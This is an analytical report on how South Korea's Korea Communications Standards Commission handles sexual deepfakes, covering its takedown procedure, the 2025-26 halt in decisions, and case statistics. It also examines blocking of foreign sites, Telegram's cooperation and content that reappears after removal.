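# How well the Korea Communications Standards Commission removes sexual deepfakes

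## How a takedown works and how to judge it

In August 2024, South Korean journalists and volunteers uncovered many Telegram chat rooms where users traded sexual deepfakes. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video made by inserting a real person's likeness without their consent. The term in Korean law is "false video." The Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), the country's content regulator, is partly responsible for getting such material off the internet. It can decide, without going to court, that a platform should delete an item or that Korean internet providers should block access to it.

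Some of the rooms had thousands of participants and could be found by searching for terms such as "humiliation room", according to Michigan Public's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*. Users copied women's pictures from social media, or secretly photographed women at home and at school, altered the pictures with AI and shared them, sometimes with people who knew the victim. The total number of rooms was unknown because many were invitation-only. The education ministry counted 617 victims in schools between January and 6 September 2024, including 588 students and 27 teachers, according to 백 and 박 (2025) in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study for the women and family foundation of Gyeonggi province. The wave had begun before August, as KCSC received nearly 6,500 requests to act on sexual deepfakes from January to July, four times as many as a year earlier.

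KCSC's chairman, Ryu Hee-rim, responded on 28 August with several promises, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms*. Counsellors would take reports 24 hours a day, all year. KCSC would more than double the number of people who monitor Telegram and other large services, refer malicious distributors to the police at once, and form a council with Telegram, Facebook, X, Instagram, YouTube and the big Korean portals to press them to remove material. It would also speed up its decisions so that deletion or blocking could follow within 24 hours. A victim could check only this 24-hour removal target against her own case, because most of the other promises are about effort, such as staffing, opening hours and meetings.

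A week later, at a forum in the National Assembly, the KCSC director in charge of digital sex crime announced a meeting with global platforms for the following month and letters to 11 foreign operators. At the same forum, an official from the agency that then supervised platforms said KCSC had too few monitoring staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms*.

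### What KCSC is, and which bodies it is not

A new law in 2008 created two watchdogs with similar names for broadcasting and telecommunications. The Korea Communications Commission is a regulator under the president, while KCSC reviews content. Human Rights Now, a Japanese organisation that visited the agencies in Seoul in September 2025, says KCSC's structure is meant to prevent state censorship. Its members and staff are publicly funded but work as private citizens, and they act only on content that is already online. The president and the National Assembly share the nominations for its nine members, three specialists each in broadcasting, communications and digital crime. KCSC has about 250 staff, 40 of them in the bureau for digital sex crime. Staff can take a report at any hour, but only the members can make the formal decision, so decisions could stop for ten months when KCSC later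 had too few members to make them.

KCSC's Korean name changed to 방송미디어통신심의위원회, or 방미심위 for short, on 1 October 2025, according to Human Rights Now. The English abbreviation stayed the same. 이데일리's *마약·도박 불법정보, ‘전자심의’로 신속 차단한다* (2026), from late August 2026, dates the renamed body's start to "last July". This can't be right, because its first chairman under the new name, Koh Kwangheon, took office on 16 April 2026, promising to restore normal operations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koh Kwangheon, Inaugural Chairman of the Broadcast Media and Communications Review Committee* (2026). As that title shows, English-language newspapers also make their own translations of the new Korean name, so KCSC appears under several names.

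The platform supervisor also changed its name. On 1 October 2025 the government replaced the Korea Communications Commission with the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, as The Asia Business Daily's *[2025 Audit] BMCC* (2025) reported. MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025) uses another English name for it. This commission supervises companies and can give them orders and fine them. Human Rights Now attributes those powers to KCSC, but it paraphrases the law as saying that KCSC gives orders after a review by "the review committee", which is KCSC itself. The passage only makes sense if the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission gives the order.

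That commission also publishes a transparency report on what the companies remove. The report for 2025 covered 83 operators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Broadcasting Media Communications Commission published transparency report on illegal filming materials* (2026). 장 (2026) reported in *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단* that the companies deleted or blocked about 140,000 items that year. This count is separate from KCSC's own work, though the two are easy to confuse.

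The national Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center (the Support Center), part of an institute under the gender equality ministry, acts on victims' behalf. It searches about 310 sites for copies of a victim's material, asks the sites to delete them and keeps monitoring afterwards. It cannot rule that an item is illegal. Jung (2024), in *South Korea lawmakers blame lack of control tower*, reported that 269,917 of the 938,651 items in deletion requests between 2020 and June 2024 were still online, and an opposition lawmaker blamed the Support Center's lack of legal authority. That is probably only part of the reason. Korean platforms are legally required to act on the Support Center's requests and rarely refuse, so much of the remaining material is presumably hosted abroad.

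The police look for the person who made or spread the video. Victims do not have to go to the police first, because KCSC can act without a suspect, a charge or a verdict. If the material sexually exploits children, a 2024 amendment that 백 and 박 describe requires the police to ask KCSC for its deletion.

### From the report to the removal

A case starts with a report or with KCSC's own monitoring. The victim or anyone else, including foreigners, can report a deepfake through KCSC's website, the chat app KakaoTalk or the phone line 1377, giving the web address, a description and, if necessary, a screenshot. (Human Rights Now gives the number as 118, but KCSC announced 1377 in 2024.) About 100 monitors also search the web, so a case can begin before the victim knows the video exists. Monitoring also covers sites that generate pornography or deepfakes with AI, and led KCSC to have 64 of them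 blocked in August 2026, according to 이데일리's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026).

Staff then check whether the item falls under the law. They may reject footage that shows only a back or a body part, because nobody could identify the person. KCSC told Human Rights Now that deepfakes were not hard to spot, since they look unnatural or are even labeled "deepfake". The police told the same group that fakes had become too precise to tell from real photographs. Telling them apart matters less for victims than for the statistics. KCSC classes sexual deepfakes and illegally filmed footage together as digital sex crime material and can have either removed, but a convincing fake could be counted as illegally filmed footage.

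Next, KCSC asks the site to remove the item voluntarily, before any member has decided on the case. Human Rights Now heard that operators accept about 97 percent of such requests, and that Korean operators accept nearly all of them in digital sex crime cases, partly because they fear public criticism. Removal is not entirely voluntary for Korean operators, because Article 22-5 of the Telecommunications Business Act requires the platforms it covers to delete or block illegally filmed material and sexual deepfakes without delay once they learn of them through a report or a request from a body such as the Support Center.

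The 97 percent rate can't describe every case, either. KCSC issued 33,869 formal requests for digital sex crime material in the first half of 2026, according to *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* (박, 2026). If those were the 3 percent of informal requests that operators refused, KCSC would have had to send more than 1.1 million informal requests in six months. More likely, the rate covers operators in regular contact with KCSC and leaves out the sites that never answer.

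If the site does nothing, the case goes to KCSC's digital crime subcommittee, whose members can decide urgent cases online in an electronic review, without meeting, according to 김 and 안 (2026), in *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다*. *방미심위, 디지털성범죄·마약·도박 ‘전자심의’ 전담 조직 만든다* (박, 2026) reported that a reorganisation on 31 August 2026 widened the use of electronic review for drugs, gambling and other illegal content, and kept meetings for matters that need discussion, such as defamation. One team now handles digital sex crime from the report to the emergency response, and a single centre deals with foreign agencies and companies. Having one team should reduce handovers, but the wider use of electronic review could slow decisions if the same members have to vote on every case.

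The members' decision takes the form of a correction request, which asks a platform to delete the item or an internet provider to block it. KCSC's authority here rests on Article 44-7 of the Network Act, which bans the circulation of illegal information. For a company within reach of Korean law, "request" understates the matter:

- A platform that doubts whether an item is illegal can ask KCSC for a ruling, and if KCSC finds that it is, the platform must delete or block it without delay.
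- The Broadcasting Media Communications Commission can fine a company that deliberately fails to act up to 3 percent of its sales, under Article 22-6 of the Telecommunications Business Act.
- Article 44-7 also provides for binding orders after a KCSC review, and for digital sex crime material the order is mandatory.

The weak point of takedowns is that Korean law doesn't cover every site. Staff at the city of Seoul's support centre told Human Rights Now that some small or illegal sites fall outside the Telecommunications Business Act, and that sites with servers abroad have no duty to follow Korean law.

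The outcome depends on where the file is hosted. A Korean platform, or a foreign one that cooperates, deletes the file, so no one in any country can view it there. If the file is on a foreign server, KCSC asks Korean internet providers to block access and also asks the larger foreign platforms to cooperate. The providers cut the connection before the content enters the country, with a technique they have used since February 2019. Users in Korea can no longer reach the page, but the file remains on the foreign server.

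KCSC then tries to stop new uploads. It computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the file and adds it to a database. Platforms and providers that meet certain legal criteria must use this database to catch identical or similar content. This protects the services that use the database, but a pornography site abroad has little reason to do so.

### Five measures

Whether a takedown "worked" depends a lot on what one counts. Five measures seem worth keeping apart.

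1. Cases decided. KCSC reviewed 17,378 cases of sexual deepfakes in the first eight months of 2026, as 유 (2026), in *끊이지 않는 딥페이크 성범죄물…8개월만에 작년 심의 건수 추월*, reported. A total like this shows how busy KCSC is. It doesn't separate deletion from access blocking, and a voluntary removal that makes a formal decision unnecessary adds nothing to it, so KCSC could serve victims better and see the number fall.
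2. Time to decision, meaning the hours from the report to the correction request. Human Rights Now gives the 24-hour claim in two versions. In one, KCSC has the item deleted or blocked within 24 hours of the report. In the other, KCSC takes up to 24 hours to decide and send its request, and the operator then needs about another day. The difference is a full day in which people can copy the video.
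3. Content deleted at source. In an education ministry survey after the crisis, 85.0 percent of students named help with deleting the footage as something victims need, more than named a quick investigation (74.2 percent), according to 백 and 박.
4. Content that reappears, at a new address or on another service, after a deletion or a block.
5. Relief for the victim. This is the hardest to count. 백 and 박 describe victims of digital sex crime who are starting to recover when yet another acquaintance writes to ask whether that is them in the video. Takedown statistics don't capture this, so the evidence has to come from victims and the people who support them.

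In a hypothetical case, a student learns one Monday evening that a foreign pornography site is showing a video with her face in it. She reports the address to KCSC at nine. Staff check the video that night and write to the site, which doesn't answer. On Tuesday afternoon the members vote online and KCSC sends a correction request to the Korean internet providers. By that evening the page no longer opens on her phone. This is a success on the first two measures, because KCSC has decided one more case and did so in less than 24 hours. It also helps her, because the people most likely to recognise her live in Korea and have lost access to that page.

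But the file is still on the server, and anyone outside Korea can still watch it. On Friday somebody who saved a copy posts it on a second foreign site, where the block on the first address has no effect. On Sunday a former classmate sends her the new link and asks if it's her. She reports that address too, KCSC has it blocked within a day, and the count of cases decided rises to two.

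## How many cases are decided, and how fast

KCSC's yearly count of sexual deepfakes rose twelvefold between 2021 and 2024, then fell by about a third in 2025. By August, the 2026 count had passed the 2025 total. These figures, which KCSC gave to two members of the National Assembly, appeared in The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant* and The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

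| Period | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | about 23,100 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

### What KCSC counts

The 17,378 cases are almost certainly decisions by KCSC to request correction, although the Korea Herald describes them as "received" and pending review. The Asia Business Daily writes of cases reviewed, but the title it gives for KCSC's data refers to correction requests. The count for 2025 was 15,808 in August and had not changed by the end of the year. Victims kept reporting during those four months. A September 2025 headline in the online newspaper Pressian, linked from 박's later article for the same paper, put that year's reports of digital sex crime above the total for all of 2024. The count stayed the same because KCSC stopped making decisions, so the table must count decisions.

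KCSC's other announcements for 2024 are consistent with the same total. It issued 6,071 correction requests for sexual deepfakes in the first half of the year (The Asia Business Daily, *Youth Also Victims"… Deepfake-Abused Fake Sexual Videos Surge 84%*), 1,519 in August, and an average of 3,789 a month from September to December (The Asia Business Daily, *Comprehensive Measures Against Deepfake Sexual Crime Videos Lead to 2.5x Increase*). That leaves about 360 of the total for July.

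The nearly 6,500 requests that KCSC reportedly received from January to July 2024 were probably requests it sent, since 6,071 plus 360 is almost the same number. The reported fourfold growth conflicts with KCSC's figure of 84 percent for the first half of 2024. At that rate, the seven-month figure can't have doubled.

The table doesn't count victims, and one video on several sites can lead to several correction requests. 박 reported for ZDNet Korea that the most common kind of deepfake KCSC acted on in the first half of 2026 put the face of a Korean entertainer, such as a pop idol, into sexual footage. A higher total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that KCSC helped more students or office workers.

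A higher count also doesn't have to mean more abuse, because KCSC finds more cases when it looks harder. The count rose from 1,519 in August 2024 to a monthly average of 3,789 after the chairman's promises that August. KCSC presented the increase as a result of those promises, saying it was taking more reports from victims, watching the main distribution channels more closely and using electronic review. It gave a similar explanation in April 2025, according to MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025), naming its own crackdown and better AI as causes of a rise in first-quarter cases from 3,541 in 2024 to 9,443 in 2025.

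### The halt of 2025 and 2026

The fall in 2025 is easier to explain than the rise before it, because KCSC had too few members to decide anything for much of the year. Kim Byung-joon, who leads KCSC's team for preventing the spread of such material, told an Amnesty International Korea forum in August 2026 that the vacancy lasted ten months and left 69,000 items of digital sex crime material unprocessed, as 박 reported for Pressian. That number covers illegally filmed footage as well as deepfakes.

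The end of the vacancy is well documented. The nine members of the renamed KCSC began their terms on 11 March 2026 and planned their first meeting for the next day, according to DigitalToday (2026). The start has to be worked out:

- Ten months before 11 March 2026 is mid-May 2025. If Kim counted up to mid-April 2026, when the new chairman took office, the start moves to mid-June.
- The case totals point to the same weeks. After the 9,443 cases of the first quarter, only 6,365 remain for the rest of 2025. At the first quarter's pace, KCSC would have reached that number around the end of May.

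So KCSC probably made all of its 2025 decisions in about five months. At that pace, it would have made roughly 38,000 over the full year, far more than in 2024. The drop in the table is therefore not evidence that abuse declined, though the 38,000 figure is not an estimate of abuse in 2025.

Kim said the seats were vacant because the members' terms had expired, but that can't be the whole explanation. The members appointed in 2021 had terms running to 22 July 2024, according to Cha's *Forced Half Launch of 5th Term Broadcasting Review Committee*, and KCSC decided more deepfake cases in the ten months after that date than ever before. In a September 2025 headline, Pressian blamed the resignation of Ryu Hee-rim, the chairman who had promised removal within 24 hours. Both explanations can be true if nobody had filled the seats that fell vacant in 2024 and Ryu's departure then left too few members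 to decide cases.

An earlier gap began in January 2021, when KCSC members' terms ended and the opposition People Power Party refused to nominate successors. The party wanted to know the president's choices first, and it objected to one expected nominee, a former head of the public broadcaster KBS, as politically biased. On 23 July, President Moon Jae-in appointed seven of the nine members, leaving the opposition's two seats empty. By then about 158,000 cases were waiting, of which about 7,000 concerned digital sex crime. Cha's later count of digital sex crime cases, in *'7.5-Month Gap' Broadcast Communications Review Committee, Solution for Late Launch*, was 8,921.

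According to Kim, in *KCSC's First Task After Official Launch*, KCSC's digital sex crime subcommittee first acted on 10 August 2021, eighteen days after appointments gave the commission members again, and issued correction requests for 52 items.

During that vacancy, KCSC's staff fell back on voluntary removal, which needs no vote. Cha's *Amid Flood of Digital Sex Crimes... Broadcasting Review Committee 5th Term Delayed* reported that staff obtained it in about 6,800 cases in roughly the first three months, 53 percent of them digital sex crime cases. A vacancy therefore mostly hurts victims whose videos are on sites that ignore informal requests, since a block by Korean internet providers requires a formal decision.

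The digital sex crime backlog grew more than five times as fast during the second halt, by about 6,900 items a month in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1,200 or 1,300 a month in 2021. In January 2022, KCSC was seeking changes to the law to prevent vacancies, which by then had become a regular feature of each new term, according to Cha. A longer vacancy still followed three years later.

### After the restart

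박 reports 33,869 correction requests for digital sex crime material in the first half of 2026: 18,604 for illegally filmed footage, 16,179 for sexual deepfakes and 86 for other material. These three figures add up to 1,000 more than the stated total. A deepfake count of 15,179 would match both the total and the article's statement that deepfakes made up 44.8 percent of it, so 16,179 is almost certainly a misprint.

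With the corrected number, the scattered announcements show KCSC's pace over more than two years. The figures for July 2024, for April 2025 to the halt, and for July and August 2026 were calculated by subtracting the counts for known periods from the published totals.

| Period | Correction requests for sexual deepfakes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 6,071 | about 1,000 |
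| July 2024 | about 360 | about 360 |
| August 2024 | 1,519 | 1,519 |
| September to December 2024 | about 15,200 | 3,789 |
| January to March 2025 | 9,443 | about 3,150 |
| April 2025 to the halt | 6,365 | about 3,200, if the halt began at the end of May |
| 12 March to June 2026 | 15,179 | about 4,200 |
| July and August 2026 | about 2,200 | about 1,100 |

In months when it had members in office, KCSC decided an average of a little over 3,000 cases a month in both 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, which is slower than in late 2024. The Korea Herald reports that the count for those eight months was 9.9 percent above the 2025 total. That comparison is misleading because KCSC could decide cases for about five months of 2025 and for less than six of the eight months in 2026.

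The steep drop after June is harder to explain. The obvious explanation is that KCSC spent the spring working through its backlog. If the backlog was gone by July, the 1,100 cases a month in July and August were all new. If new cases had also arrived at that rate since March, then as a rough estimate, only about 4,000 of the 15,179 deepfakes in the first half were new and some 11,000 were from the backlog.

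That assumption is doubtful. KCSC had 69,000 items waiting and issued 33,869 correction requests by the end of June. Platforms also acted voluntarily in 18,643 cases in the half-year, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Even if all these actions had dealt with old items, about 16,500 old items would have been left, and new reports kept coming in. Some of the old pages had presumably disappeared on their own, which would have let staff close those cases without a decision. If most of the remaining pages had disappeared, KCSC had caught up by the summer; otherwise, it slowed down while thousands of items were still waiting. The number of cases open at the end of June would show which happened.

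Only 36 percent of the combined voluntary and formal actions in that half-year were voluntary, so the operators who accept about 97 percent of informal requests evidently host less than half of the material KCSC handles.

### The 24-hour claim

KCSC has described its speed in much the same terms for years. Its announcement for the first half of 2024 already mentioned daily electronic reviews and correction requests within 24 hours, The Asia Business Daily reported. When Ryu promised faster decisions in August 2024, he applied the 24 hours to deletion or blocking, not just to the request. Two years later, Kim said that KCSC completes its review within 24 hours of becoming aware of an item and has the item blocked.

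The target counts time from KCSC "becoming aware" of an item, which is convenient for KCSC. If a video has been online for three weeks when the student in it finds out and reports it, those three weeks don't count. If one of KCSC's own monitors finds the video, the clock starts when the monitor sees it. KCSC could therefore meet the target every time and still be months late from the victim's point of view. It is also unclear whether the clock starts when a report arrives or only after staff have checked the address and confirmed that the law covers the item.

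If the measured time ends at the decision, it also excludes the time a platform or internet provider takes to act. Kim said at the same forum that foreign sites rarely comply with KCSC's removal requests, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). When a site doesn't comply, a quick decision can at most get the content blocked quickly within Korea.

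KCSC announces how many correction requests it has issued, but not the median wait or the share of cases it decided within a day. Outsiders therefore can't currently check whether it meets its 24-hour target for urgent reports. It may well do so for most of them in a normal month, since it holds electronic reviews every day.

The average wait during the vacancy can be estimated roughly. If the 69,000 items arrived evenly over ten months, and KCSC had decided all of them on its first day back, the average wait would have been five months. The real average for the items it decided must have been longer, since the work took until at least the summer. KCSC's staff explained the 24-hour procedure to Human Rights Now in September 2025, in the middle of the vacancy, when KCSC didn't have enough members to carry it out.

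A useful figure would be the share of victims' reports that KCSC decided within 24 hours of receiving them, including those received during the vacancy. KCSC should be able to produce it easily, because its online voting system presumably records when each report came in and when members voted.

### Nine reviewers and a new unit

KCSC had eight people reviewing digital sex crime material in 2021 and nine in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, which cited data KCSC gave the lawmaker Cho Incheol. The average workload more than doubled, from 136 cases a day in 2020 to 347 in 2024. If nine people share 347 cases, each has about 39 a day, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Cho called for more staff and a bigger budget, and KCSC had asked for both in January 2025.

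The newspaper's headline calls the nine reviewers "monitoring staff", but they are separate from the roughly 100 monitors who search the web. Ryu promised to more than double the number of monitors, which would give the same nine reviewers more videos to check.

Cho may be right that the shortage of reviewers makes KCSC slow, but the totals don't prove it. The monthly number of deepfake decisions rose two and a half times in the autumn of 2024, with hardly any more reviewers than in 2021. After the restart in 2026, KCSC issued about 9,300 correction requests a month for all digital sex crime material, compared with about 6,000 in the first half of 2024. This may be partly because staff had prepared cases during the vacancy, so the new members only had to vote. The totals don't show whether the reviewers became less careful or the victims waited longer.

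KCSC most recently responded to its workload by reorganising on 31 August 2026. The bureau that used to handle only digital sex crime now has one team for that, one for gambling, illegal finance and copyright, and one for drugs and material that encourages suicide, as 박 reported for ZDNet Korea. A new digital innovation team is to bring AI and automation into reviews. KCSC said it would add staff later but didn't say how many. Part of the plan dates back to at least January 2022, when KCSC wanted to extend urgent electronic review to gambling and drugs, according to Cha.

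The published case totals end with August 2026, so they can't yet show whether the new unit is faster. The unit will also depend on KCSC having enough members to vote, and all nine members' terms end on the same day, 10 March 2029.

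## What happens on foreign sites and Telegram

After its members vote, KCSC usually sends the correction request to Korean internet providers, because the site hosting the video is outside its jurisdiction. From January to July 2024, KCSC issued 42,407 correction requests for digital sex crime material. Of these, 42,138, or 99 percent, were to block access to foreign pornography and file-sharing sites, according to *Digital Sex Crimes, Telegram Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg* in Asia Economy (The Asia Business Daily in English). The newspaper counted three deletions in Korea, all on the portal Naver.

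Kim Byung-joon told the Amnesty forum in August 2026 that foreign sites rarely delete what KCSC asks them to and that KCSC has no practical way to compel them, according to The Korea Times. Around 2020, a lawmaker's office found that big foreign platforms such as Google and Twitter had removed only 32 percent of the digital sex crime material KCSC asked them to delete, according to Asia Economy. KCSC told Human Rights Now that operators now accept about 97 percent of its informal requests. If that figure is right, the big platforms comply far more often than they did around 2020, while pornography sites still rarely do.

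A team leader at the Support Center told the same forum that 95.5 percent of the 26,658 sites the center had collected by the end of 2025 ran on foreign servers. She called deletion virtually impossible without a system that works across borders, 박 reported. The percentage is a share of sites, so a site with one video counts as much as a site with thousands. According to Asia Economy's *Integrated Government Response Led by the Gender Equality Ministry* (2026), a government briefing in August 2026 put the foreign share at over 99 percent. That figure may be higher because the briefing covered a narrower set of sites.

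The foreign sites are mostly hosted in the United States, which had 70.8 percent of the servers, according to Asia Economy's *Digital Sex Crimes*. Australia had 5.7 percent and the Netherlands 5.6 percent. The Support Center has connected its deletion system to that of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US, and has begun working with Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. Both organisations deal with the sexual abuse of children, so working with them could help a 15-year-old whose classmates made a deepfake of her, but probably does little for adult victims.

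The police also depend on foreign companies, but for information about suspects rather than deletion. They sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 15,466, or 58 percent, according to figures from the forum. The figures came without a time period, so they can't show whether cooperation is improving.

### What a block does

When someone opens a page, the browser normally sends the site's name before the encrypted connection begins. A Korean internet provider can read that name and cut the connection if the site is on its block list. Because the provider can't see which page the user wants, it can block a whole pornography site but not a single post on X or a single Telegram channel. KCSC needs the platform to delete that content.

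A virtual private network (VPN) gets around the block by sending traffic through a server in another country, so the Korean provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

Content delivery networks, such as Cloudflare, make a site's original server harder to find and its files harder to remove. They keep copies of the files on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. Visitors connect to the network and often can't see where the original server is. If a hosting company drops the site, the operator can move the files to another host behind the same network, and visitors may not notice. These networks may also inflate the American share of the servers, if the Support Center sometimes recorded the network's location instead of the original server's.

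The government analysed 34,628 sites that the Support Center had come across since 2018 and found that 6,683 still worked and carried illegal pornography. Of these, 3,832 opened on an ordinary Korean connection and 2,851 opened only through a foreign VPN, according to Asia Economy's *Analysis of 30,000 Illegal Pornographic Sites Reveals 6,683 Still Accessible*. Blocking therefore seems to keep ordinary users in Korea away from at most 43 percent of these sites.

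That is a poor result, but it may not all be KCSC's fault. The analysis covered sites collected up to May 2026, when KCSC was still working through its backlog from the vacancy, and it doesn't show how many of the 3,832 sites anyone had asked KCSC to block. Another 14,615 sites had closed. Some may be real successes, but operators may have moved others to a new address.

One of the sites open to ordinary users had about 210,000 videos on a board for "Korean adult content" and accepted payment in won. Asia Economy's *Even After Takedown Requests, 210,000 'Korean Adult Content' Videos Flood Overseas Site* reports that the gender equality ministry asked the operator several times to delete illegal recordings, got no answer, and then asked the hosting company to suspend the service. The newspaper pointed out that the board held more videos than the large platforms had removed in all of 2025.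 The comparison is a bit unfair because the board may have grown over many years and nobody has established how many of its videos are illegal.

The ministry's approach to the hosting company became part of a wider plan in August 2026. Three government agencies will jointly ask foreign hosts and content delivery networks to stop serving such sites, and will pass Korean victims' complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. They are also considering a law that would let investigators hack into the sites to collect evidence and delete the videos, with Britain and Australia as models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to allow lawful hacking by investigators* (2026). Only hacking would not need a foreign company's or agency's cooperation, but investigators would first have to find the original server.

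KCSC also blocks sites that make the images. 이데일리 reported that some of the 64 AI generators it blocked in August 2026 worked from photographs of real people. Blocking a generator could prevent more harm than blocking a finished video. More than 90 percent of the deepfake suspects in a 2025 police crackdown were in their teens or twenties, and an investigator told the Amnesty forum that many seemed to have treated deepfakes as entertainment among friends. Some of them might give up if the site didn't open. But a VPN gets around these blocks too, new generators are easy to find, and a block doesn't remove images already made. Comparing traffic from Korea to these sites before and after the block would show whether it made a difference.

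### Telegram

Telegram deleted 25 sexual deepfakes at KCSC's request in early September 2024, a few days after the chat rooms became a national scandal. KCSC sent the request, marked urgent, on a Sunday, and Telegram confirmed the deletion on Tuesday. Telegram also opened an email address just for KCSC, according to Kim's *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request*. KCSC wanted a hotline as well, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram apologizes for handling of deepfake porn content in Korea*.

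This was a smaller change than it seemed. KCSC had been sending Telegram requests since 2019, and Telegram had complied, though not fully in at least one period. It never wrote back, so KCSC's staff had to check by hand whether the content was gone. In about a month in 2020, KCSC asked Telegram to act on 133 group chats, and Telegram deleted 87 of them (65 percent). Koo reports in *KCSC Deletes 133 Telegram Group Chats* that the other 46 went to KCSC's members for a formal review, though the headline credits KCSC with deleting all 133.

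At a meeting in late September 2024, Telegram promised zero tolerance and the immediate removal of deepfake pornography, The Korea Times (2024) reported. It is hard to tell whether it kept that promise, because KCSC's results for the first half of 2026, as reported by 박, give one total for all voluntary removals and no separate figure for Telegram. Twenty-five videos are also too few to judge a service of that size.

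Telegram answered more than 95 percent of Korean police requests for investigative data from October 2024 to June 2025, according to *Telegram increases cooperation with Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025). This is a big change for a company known for protecting anonymity, and it should make arrests easier. However, the response rate doesn't measure how quickly Telegram deletes videos. Some offenders had also moved to other encrypted apps by March 2025, according to *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (The Korea Times, 2025).

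A case outside Korea also gives reason for doubt. In April 2026, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Telegram was meeting its duty to keep child sexual abuse material off the service, after seeing evidence that users were sharing it there. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that Telegram failed in this duty, and the case concerns a different country and only part of the material KCSC handles.

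Even if Telegram cooperated fully, KCSC could only ask it to delete what KCSC knows about. KCSC's monitors can search for public channels and open them like any other user. They can also follow links reported by victims or by people in the chat. But they can't see inside an invitation-only group without an invitation, and KCSC has no power to search private conversations. Telegram itself can't read messages in its "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted. If a few classmates share a deepfake in a private group, KCSC will probably never learn of it unless one of them tells someone.

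Few correction requests concern Telegram, which bears on whether it or the foreign pornography sites are the bigger problem. The lawmaker who obtained the data called Telegram the tip of the iceberg. Of the 42,407 requests in the first seven months of 2024, 78 concerned Telegram and 188 Twitter. Sexual deepfakes accounted for 6,542 of the total, so even if all 78 Telegram cases were deepfakes, they would make up only 1.2 percent of the deepfake requests.

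He was probably right by volume, but the data exaggerate the difference. They end before the August crisis, after which KCSC increased its monitoring of Telegram. They also leave out voluntary removals, including any by Telegram, and can't include the private rooms.

The Support Center's figures are a useful check because its work starts from victims' requests. In 2025, illegal sites accounted for 51.6 percent of its deletion work, search engines for 25.3 percent and social media for 13.5 percent. Excluding search engines, which only link to the material, illegal sites account for 69 percent, still a clear majority but far below 99 percent. KCSC is right to spend most of its effort on pornography sites. But for a student whose deepfake is going around her school, the chat room her classmates use may matter more than a foreign site none of them has heard of.

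### Content that comes back

KCSC's announcements count correction requests and voluntary removals, but they don't give the share of content that reappears. The newspaper article *Even after deletion, it went back up* (Kim, 2026) reports that sites on foreign servers refuse deletion requests or post the same video again, and that some create new ways to reach them after being blocked. An official at the gender equality ministry told the newspaper that the law has penalties for refusing to delete content, but that they had almost never been imposed.

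To get around blocks, free sites often have backup sites with the same content, and many operators keep changing their web addresses, which officials call "domain shuttling". The news site iNews24 reported that government analysts had identified 385 groups of sites, each apparently run by a single operator, and that some operators ran more than 20 sites at once. Under the August plan, KCSC would treat a site as already reviewed if it is identical or similar to one it has reviewed before. That should shorten the wait for a second block, since members wouldn't have to start a new review for each address.

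The closest figure to a return rate for blocked sites comes from copyright cases. About two in three requests to block copyright-infringing sites concern copies of sites that are already blocked, according to 이데일리's *불법사이트 차단 3건 중 2건이 ‘복제판’…방미통위 “우회 차단 한계* (2026). Pornography sites also depend on advertising, so their operators have the same reason to bring them back, and the rate could be similar. But this wouldn't show how often deepfakes themselves reappear, because a deepfake can spread to an unrelated site, and a blocked site can return without it.

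The Support Center handled 318,020 deletion cases for 10,637 victims in 2025, about 30 per victim. These could be copies of one video on different sites, different videos on one site, or repeated uploads of the same video. The number of new victims fell by 10.3 percent, while the number receiving continued support rose by 26.3 percent. This may be a sign that content keeps circulating, as the newspaper suggests, but part of the rise could come from the crisis. Many people who first asked for help in late 2024 would have counted as continuing victims in 2025, even if the Support Center was only watching for copies and found none.

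KCSC could measure how often deepfakes reappear by taking all the files it acted on in one month and searching for them again after 30 and 90 days. The hashes it already computes would make the search easier. The rate would be the share of those files found at a new address. KCSC would need to count files rather than web addresses, because one video can lead to many correction requests, and it should report deletions and blocks separately. The result would still be too low, since searches miss private groups and heavily edited copies, but it would be much better than no figure.

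### What the platforms remove themselves

Large platforms, both Korean and foreign, have to publish yearly figures on illegally filmed footage, sexual deepfakes and sexual material involving minors. *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases* (Kim, 2026) gives the 2025 figures, and Asia Economy's *180,000 Illegal Recordings Deleted by Naver, Kakao, and Google Last Year* gives those for 2024. The 2023 figures are calculated from the increases reported for 2024.

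| Year | Reports received | Deleted or blocked | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 144,813 | 81,578 | 56 percent |
| 2024 | 231,261 | 181,204 | 78 percent |
| 2025 | 185,662 | 140,996 | 76 percent |

Removals fell by 22.2 percent in 2025. Reports fell by 19.7 percent according to the government's totals, although it gave the figure as 17.7 percent. The government attributed these declines to platforms' systems for blocking illegal material before it appears, which stopped over a million uploads that year. This may well be part of the explanation, since a blocked video doesn't need to be reported or removed.

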